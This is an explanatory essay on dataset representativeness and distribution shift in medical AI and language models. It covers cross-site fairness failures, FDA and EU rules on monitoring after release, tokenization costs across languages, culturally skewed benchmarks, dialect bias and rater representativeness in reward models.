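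To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a diagram of causes. Age and sex affect which conditions people get, and all of these affect the photograph. They then tested each item while holding its causes constant. If the Colombian patients had different conditions only because they were older, weighting the patients to match on age and sex would remove the difference. The weights came from a classifier of the kind described in step 2. On random halves of the same data, the test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. It also detected a shift that the researchers had created on purpose.

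The American and Colombian data differed in patients' ages, the frequency of skin conditions and the photographs, so no single correction from unlabelled data would have been enough. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. After patients were matched on age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition still differed significantly in frequency. The photographs also differed between American and Colombian patients with the same condition, age and sex. Among women over 65 with one common harmless growth, for example, the typical American case had three pictures and the typical Colombian case had five.

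The test has limits, which Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on the diagram being right, and it can't cover variables, such as income, that weren't recorded in both places. It may also miss a real shift when there are few cases. A significant result is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but the lack of one doesn't show that the two places are alike.

### A correction that backfired in cardiac units

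The same team's second experiment used data from one Boston hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients from two specialised heart units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both places, so someone looking only at that figure would have thought nothing had changed. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the model served worse in the general units and among those it served better in the heart units.

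The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise its error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units but grew to 11.4 in the heart units. The adjustment probably helped the wrong ages in the heart units, because it was fitted to a pattern they did not share. The most important difference between the units was probably why each patient had been admitted, which was not in the model's data.

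### 3,456 chest X-ray models

Two case studies can't show how common such failures are. To study this, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. The four tasks were detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a collapsed lung, and recognising scans with nothing wrong. The team combined six training methods, including group DRO, with many settings, and tested the models on the five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They defined fairness as a small gap between groups in how often models made the error that most endangers patients, which is declaring a sick person healthy or missing a disease.

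Methods for correcting unfairness often worked at the hospital where the models were trained. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart missed cases at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Some of these methods closed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy also carried over well, in that models that were more accurate in Boston tended to be more accurate elsewhere. Fairness was much less consistent. The team looked at 16 combinations of a task and an attribute such as age or race. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung by sex and race combined. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. In the other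 eight, a model's fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to its fairness elsewhere, but a buyer can't know in advance which combinations those will be.

There is less evidence on race than on age and sex, because only the Boston and California collections recorded patients' race. The findings on whether racial fairness transfers therefore come from a single outside hospital system.

Yang and colleagues also show how to trace a new gap to the group responsible:

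new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error) − (change in group 2's error)

One model, trained in California to recognise healthy scans, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often there. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than in California for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left it 3.2 points higher for women than for men. Because the model had been fair in California, the hospital would do best to find out what was different about its scans of women rather than rebalance the model.

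Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing among the models when a developer has no data from the place of use, over 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This rule is sensible when nothing better is available, but it is unsuitable where an attribute is a real cause of the disease, as sex is for breast cancer. All eight rules did worse, on average, than choosing a model using results from the new place.

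### Medical systems in use

Most published work on products already on sale is about overall accuracy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review of studies that tested programs in different clinical settings, found that specificity (the share of healthy people a program correctly clears) fell by as much as 24% at outside sites. Sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) stayed above 85% in most outside tests. In the worst case, a program that cleared 95% of healthy patients at its original site might clear only about 70% elsewhere, raising false alarms from 50 to almost 300 per 1,000 healthy patients. The review found that training on data from several centres helped.

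Such figures don't show which patients got the false alarms, and few studies of these products could show that. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients from the start, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, with small and uniform groups of patients and little analysis by subgroup. Lunde adds that other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so a device can be used in a poorer country that wasn't represented in any of its testing.

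### If the population keeps changing

One objection to the earlier sections is that no dataset can represent a population that keeps changing. Patients age, clinics replace their scanners, and doctors change how they treat and diagnose. A test set that was representative when built may be out of date by the time a regulator has read the results. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) accepts much of this. It describes retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks as useful for a baseline, but says "they are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments." The objection implies that money spent on balanced datasets would do more good if hospitals spent it on local testing and monitoring.

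The objection is right that a test set can't guarantee future performance, and the evidence from Boston and Colombia strongly supports local testing. But monitoring is slow for underrepresented groups. Suppose a clinic sees 200 patients a month, 5% of them from the smaller group in the earlier example. The clinic needs known outcomes for about 150 patients from this group to have an 80% chance of noticing that the group's error has risen from 12% to 20%. At ten patients a month, that takes 15 months. By then about 30 of them will have had a wrong result, 12 more than at the old rate. For its other patients, who number 190 a month, the clinic would have the same evidence within a few weeks.

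Monitoring also finds harm only after it has begun, and only if somebody recorded which patients belong to the group. A representative test set can reveal a 20% error before anyone relies on the system. Clinics could detect problems sooner by pooling their results, since 15 clinics would collect as much data in one month as a single clinic would in 15 months. Pooling helps if the clinics share the cause of the problem, such as a faulty software update, but not if the cause is a bad camera at one clinic.

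A test set and a local sample can't replace each other. Builders should use the test set to find weaknesses that are likely to appear anywhere, and buyers should use a local sample to find those that depend on the place. Monitoring can then be kept for detecting later changes, which is its best use. When money is short, a hospital whose patients differ greatly from those in the test set should pay for the local sample first.

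### What regulators ask for after release

American rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that involve their devices. But missed diagnoses in a small group may never look like a malfunction, because each case on its own could be an ordinary mistake.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release. The plan could cover changes in patient demographics, disease rates, device inputs and user behaviour, as well as how the maker will correct problems and inform users. For testing before release, the draft suggests using at least three geographically diverse American sites, generally different from those that supplied the development data. It also recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. However, a group need not be large enough for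 a statistically reliable result unless the maker makes a specific claim about it, so a maker could follow the guidance and still miss a large difference in performance between groups.

The draft is also weaker on monitoring than it first seems. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for these devices, though it may require one for a new type of device or as a condition of approving a high-risk device. Taylor reports that finalising this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

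If monitoring shows that a model needs retraining, the manufacturer may not have to apply to the FDA again. A 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance how they will modify a device and check the result. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's final guidance on these plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has also ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them.

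Regulators may soon depend more heavily on monitoring. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can answer the same question differently each time. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The FDA says the paper sets no policy. If the FDA adopted the idea, small groups would bear most of the risk, because problems that affect them take longest to detect.

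Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, once the rules for such systems apply. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor their operation. Neither article explicitly requires error rates by group. Hugh Harvey, writing in PharmaTimes, argues that the shift in Britain, the EU and the United States towards oversight after release will benefit patients only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it (*Sharp focus*, 2026).

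Hospitals will have to do much of this work. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that it has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he advised buyers to ask who was in the data behind a device and whether the hospitals already using it have patients similar to the buyer's. He also told them to decide before installation who has the authority to switch it off. Otherwise, a hospital could measure a 20% error rate in one group and keep using the device while its committees decided who was responsible.

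## Applying the checks to language models

A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. People use it to translate, draft letters, study and ask about their health, so its target population is nearly everyone. But its training data was not drawn as a sample of that population. Most of the text comes from the web, so it over-represents the people who publish there and the languages they write in.

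### Languages on the web and languages people speak

Many developers take their training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have "always been biased towards English content". *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the share of pages in each of 30 languages in a March 2026 crawl, and the number of people who speak each as a first or second language. For some of these languages, the table compares the share of pages with the share of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people who speak the language. The last column is the representation ratio.

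| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of people | Share of pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| German | 135 | 1.6% | 6.0% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 13% | 5.0% | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.15 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.01 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.0045% | 0.038% | 8.5 |

A model needs a certain amount of text to learn a language, however many people speak it, so the number of pages matters more than the ratio. Icelandic has the highest ratio in the table but far fewer pages than German. It still has almost four times as many pages as Tagalog, which has about 200 times as many speakers. Burkert and colleagues point out that much of the Philippine web is in English.

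The ratios also depend on how one counts speakers. Only about 372 million people speak English as a first language, and counting only them raises the ratio for English from 2.3 to about 9. Including second-language speakers is reasonable for a lawyer in Lagos who works in English all day, but less so for someone who can read a road sign in English and would rather describe a child's fever in Hausa.

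A crawl may also differ from the web it samples. According to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which introduces a dataset for Indian languages, Hindi makes up about 0.2% of Common Crawl. Hindi has some 611 million speakers, so its ratio is about 0.03. But OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts Hindi at 3.8% of all web pages, which would raise the ratio to about 0.5. OBDILCI's figures are partly estimates. It puts English at 20% of pages, while W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts sites instead of pages, had English at 49.5% in August 2026. If OBDILCI is right about Hindi, the crawl missed a good deal of Hindi text that developers could collect for training. If not, somebody has to digitise or write more Hindi text.

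A web crawl also doesn't show exactly what a model was trained on. Developers filter the pages and add books, code and other text, and they often don't publish the final mix.

### Why some languages cost more to process

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into units called tokens. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes, the smallest units in which a computer stores text, and finding the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample. They add that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit and repeat until the vocabulary is full. The sample is therefore another reference dataset. If it is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several tokens. Each Amharic letter takes three bytes, so in the worst case a four-letter Amharic word needs twelve tokens.

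The usual measure of the difference is the tokenization premium:

premium = tokens needed in the language / tokens needed in English for the same content

Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured the premium for 31 languages using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights available in all of them. With older tokenizers, the premium reached 10.0 for Amharic, 6.9 for Bengali and 5.5 for Yoruba. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer, it was 6.8, 1.7 and 3.1, respectively.

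The premium depends partly on the text, and a legal declaration differs from everyday language. *The African Language Tax* (2026) tested the same OpenAI tokenizer on a standard set of translated sentences. The median premium for African languages was 1.88, and premiums ranged from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, which has its own script. Script explains only part of this variation. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet but had the highest premium of the languages that *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) tested with this tokenizer, possibly because of its many accent marks.

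Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so at a premium of 6.8, a job that costs $10 in English costs $68 in Amharic. Models can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. A limit that fits 100 pages of English would fit about 15 of those pages translated into Amharic. Doubling the number of tokens also raises the cost of training, though for most models by less than the fourfold increase that *The Token Tax* (2025) reports, because only part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

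Accuracy may suffer as well. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study of 16 African languages in which more tokens per word went with lower accuracy. This doesn't prove that the tokenizer caused the lower accuracy, since the languages it splits most finely also tend to have the least training text.

Buyers can reduce the cost by shopping around. For Bengali, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* found a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o and about 4.5 with two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Burkert and colleagues calculate that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's. Buyers can't easily replace the tokenizer of a finished model, because the model would have to relearn how to read its input.

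Developers can build the vocabulary from a more balanced sample, or choose each new unit to help whichever language the tokenizer currently handles worst, much as group DRO favours the worst-served group in training. Câmara also tested a Brazilian tokenizer built for Portuguese. It needed fewer tokens than any of the other six for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of the global South, perhaps because several of them share spelling conventions with Portuguese. But in some other scripts it replaced up to half the text with an "unknown" marker.

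### American questions in 42 languages

Developers often report a model's ability in languages other than English using its score on a translated English test. A common choice is MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from algebra to law. It is flawed as a reference dataset for the whole world because some questions assume knowledge of places where few speakers of the target language live, and some translations are poor.

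For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators to read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and mark any that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 28% did. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. All the questions in one subject, on moral judgement, refer to the moral standards of the United States. Even when translated perfectly into Swahili, these questions still test knowledge of the United States, so a high score partly reflects that knowledge.

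The team then machine-translated the test into 41 languages, and speakers of some of those languages checked samples. They changed 36.9% of the translations they reviewed. Some changes were probably stylistic, so the share with real errors was lower, but an uncorrected error can make a model look worse at a language than it is.

To test whether culture affects comparisons between models, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 of them on the mixed set of questions, then on the culturally neutral and culturally specific questions separately. Averaged across languages, 3.4 rankings changed on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the specific ones. The difference between these figures overstates the effect of culture. Neutral questions make up 72% of the mixed set, so the neutral and mixed rankings were bound to be similar. The subjects also differ. More than half of the specific questions come from the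 humanities, while 45% of the neutral ones come from science, technology and mathematics, so a model that is good at history would move up on the specific questions whatever country they were about.

The difference in subjects reversed one result. On the full set, models scored higher on culturally specific questions than on neutral ones, because they were better at the humanities than at science and medicine. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, they scored lower on the culturally specific ones. Singh and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the two kinds separately, but a developer should also compare them within each subject.

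### Tests written in the language itself

Local exam papers avoid both faults. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models' scores on several tests with their rankings on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In Chinese, scores on a test made from Chinese exam questions had a correlation of 0.68 with the visitors' ranking. The correlation for MMLU in Chinese was 0.47 with machine translation and 0.49 with human translation. Better translation made almost no difference, and the choice of questions seemed to matter more.

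That comparison covers only one language, which is very widely spoken. Translation also did no obvious harm in subjects that are the same everywhere. In Chinese, translated mathematics and science tests had correlations of 0.86 and 0.82, both higher than the local exam's. A developer with little money could reasonably translate arithmetic questions and spend the budget on writing new ones about local law, health services and history.

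Wu and colleagues also surveyed 2,024 papers with tests in languages other than English, published from 2021 to 2024. English was still the most common language, even though the survey excluded English-only tests. Most of the tests (61.4%) were not translations, but at least 40% came from five countries: China, India, Germany, Britain and the United States. About two-thirds tested only tasks such as choosing or labelling an answer, but in the six languages whose chats Wu and colleagues examined, 30% to 45% of requests were for help with writing. The tests were therefore unrepresentative in their tasks as well as their languages. Only 4.5% of the material came from health and 3.8% from law, though mistakes in these fields can do serious harm.

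For *M-GATE*, Burkert and colleagues asked three linguists per language to write sentences that were either correct or contained one definite grammatical error. In a Finnish example meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", the word for "Thailand" has the wrong ending, and three of five models missed the error. The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of those five models misjudged, and the final test used the hardest of them. The best of the 53 models tested scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On sentences not selected for difficulty, scores were between 0.68 and 0.94. The hard set is useful for comparing models in one language, but a Finnish publisher can't use it to estimate how many ordinary mistakes a model will miss.

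### Dialects within a language

A language can have plenty of training text while one of its dialects has hardly any. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Filters meant to remove low-quality or offensive text contribute to this shortage by discarding a disproportionate amount of text in the dialect. An audit that recorded only "English" would not reveal the shortage.

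Training on more text in a dialect would not necessarily improve how models treat its speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) examined what models associate with African American English when race isn't mentioned. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans only with positive words such as "brilliant" when race was explicit, but only with negative words such as "lazy" when dialect was the only clue. The contrast was especially strong in these two models, which developers had trained on people's ratings.

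The study's explanation is that developers work to suppress open racism but take no comparable steps against hidden racism, and seldom test for it. Their test sets name groups in standard English but leave out the way members of those groups may write. Testers can fill this gap with fairly little effort by writing the same job application or medical question in two dialects, keeping every fact the same, and counting how often the model's advice changes. People who speak the dialect should write or check the texts, since a test that used crude imitations would measure the model's response to those instead of to the dialect.

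The training process may add to the problem. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings how to score answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports earlier research in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English and were about 4% less accurate on them. A language model trained to get high scores would learn to avoid the dialect. These results come mostly from older models, so anyone choosing a current model should repeat the test.

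Speakers of languages without a single agreed written standard are also hard to represent, because a test needs correct answers. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a widely accepted written standard and an authority to define it. This rule excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. It makes the scoring fairer but leaves out people whom models may serve particularly badly.

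### The people who rate the answers

When developers train a language model on human ratings, the raters are a reference sample too. They choose between two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If most raters are young graduates in one country, the language model learns their idea of a polite, helpful or balanced answer and applies it to all its users.

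*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to make such effects visible. It recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States, and concentrated on values and controversial questions, where people were likely to disagree. Participants described what they generally wanted from a model, then rated its answers in conversations. Each rating has a pseudonymous code that links it to the rater's profile, so researchers can count disagreements by group, which is impossible when a dataset keeps only the winning answer. But the dataset leaves out people who don't speak English.

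Votes that people volunteer are less representative. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection linked to Chatbot Arena. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users, and Chinese for 1.8%, compared with 19.4%. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian appeared once each. Given one conversation in 600, the true share of Hindi could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, which is still below the Hindi-speaking share of internet users, about 4.8%. Wu and colleagues compared their tests with human judgements from the same site, so those judgements also have a sampling problem.

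A representative set of raters would not be enough if the reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody. It is usually fitted so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose 80% of the majority prefer answer A, but only 10% of a minority do. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings gives the higher score to whichever answer more than half of the ratings favor.

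| Minority's share of the raters | Ratings for A | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | A |
| 10% | 73% | A |
| 30% | 59% | A |
| 50% | 45% | B |

If the minority makes up 10% of the population, a perfectly representative sample leads to the same answer as a sample that leaves the minority out. The answer changes only when the minority's share passes about 43%, and then the majority gets the answer it dislikes. If the two groups disagree in this way on 100 questions, the minority gets its preferred answer on none of them, although it cast a tenth of the votes. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change a model, so the model may still give the other answer occasionally.

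The oximeter's single calibration curve had the same problem: changing the mix of volunteers moved the error from one group to another. A language model can instead vary its answer by asking what the user wants, presenting both views, or using separate scores for groups that differ. Separate scores require knowing or guessing the user's group, and a wrong guess can be insulting. Averaging is still right when a question has a correct answer and the raters' differences are mistakes. Records of who gave each rating help distinguish such mistakes from real differences between groups, since random mistakes should not depend on the rater's group.

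### Will larger models close the gaps?

Some people expect these gaps between languages to disappear as models improve. A model that has learned from English text how to treat a burn may not need to learn it again from Hausa text. This transfer depends on low separation in the model's internal representation, which means that the model represents a Hausa sentence and its English translation similarly. On this view, scores in small languages should keep rising even if the amount of text in them hardly grows, and a language's share of the web should matter less with each generation of models.

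The opposing view is that transfer from other languages carries over general knowledge but can't supply a language's words, grammar and local facts. If that is right, languages will continue to rank in roughly the same order, the gaps will be widest on local knowledge, and a language will catch up mainly after somebody collects data for it.

Recent results give the optimists considerable support. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports significant improvement in languages other than English. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly on a translated science test, according to OpenAI.

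| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 6.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

The gap between English and Amharic shrank from 74 points to 23. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Amharic score was far below chance on four-option questions, so it probably gave no usable answer to many of them. Later gains on translated tests have been smaller. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that GPT-5's reasoning version was slightly better than its predecessor o3 on translated MMLU in languages such as Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in French, German and Spanish. These changes are small, so they are weak evidence for either view.

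The broadest recent evidence is the translation part of *M-GATE*, which Burkert and colleagues ran on models released up to June 2026. Each model translated the same 100 English sentences into another language and then, without seeing the originals, back into English. Three other models judged how much of the meaning had survived, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists. Because the English sentences were the same for every language, the results can be compared between languages, but they also reflect how hard it is to translate between each language and English.

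In the ten languages with the least support, the average rose from 0.33 for the earliest models to 0.51 for the latest, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. In the nine best-supported languages other than English, it rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap between the averages fell from 0.49 to 0.34, partly because scores near the top have little room to rise, but the gain of 0.18 in the least-supported languages is still substantial.

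The order of the languages supports the other side. Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29, and the correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of the crawl was 0.86. The correlation was almost as high without the Indo-European languages, so similarity to English does not explain it. Based on German and Fijian alone, each tenfold increase in a language's share of the crawl goes with a score about 0.12 higher. Few small languages have enough text available for even one tenfold increase.

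Maltese is the most instructive exception, scoring about 0.74 with only 0.003% of the pages in the crawl. Burkert and colleagues think this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, so institutions produce carefully translated documents in it. If so, a modest amount of good parallel text can help as much as a huge amount of ordinary web text does for other languages. This is encouraging for anyone planning to collect data, but the second view also predicts it.

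None of these results separates the effect of transfer from that of better data, because newer models tend to be larger and may also have been trained on more text in small languages. To separate the two, developers could keep the Hausa text fixed, train a series of larger models on growing amounts of English, and test each model in Hausa on general science and on northern Nigeria. If transfer is enough, both scores should keep rising; otherwise, the score on northern Nigeria should level off well before the science score.

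For now, the optimists have the better case on general knowledge in languages with a fair amount of text, and the pessimists have the better case on the smallest languages. Scale also doesn't fix some other gaps. A larger model with the same tokenizer uses just as many tokens for a page of Amharic, and a reward model fitted to pooled ratings still gives the majority's preferred answer a higher score.
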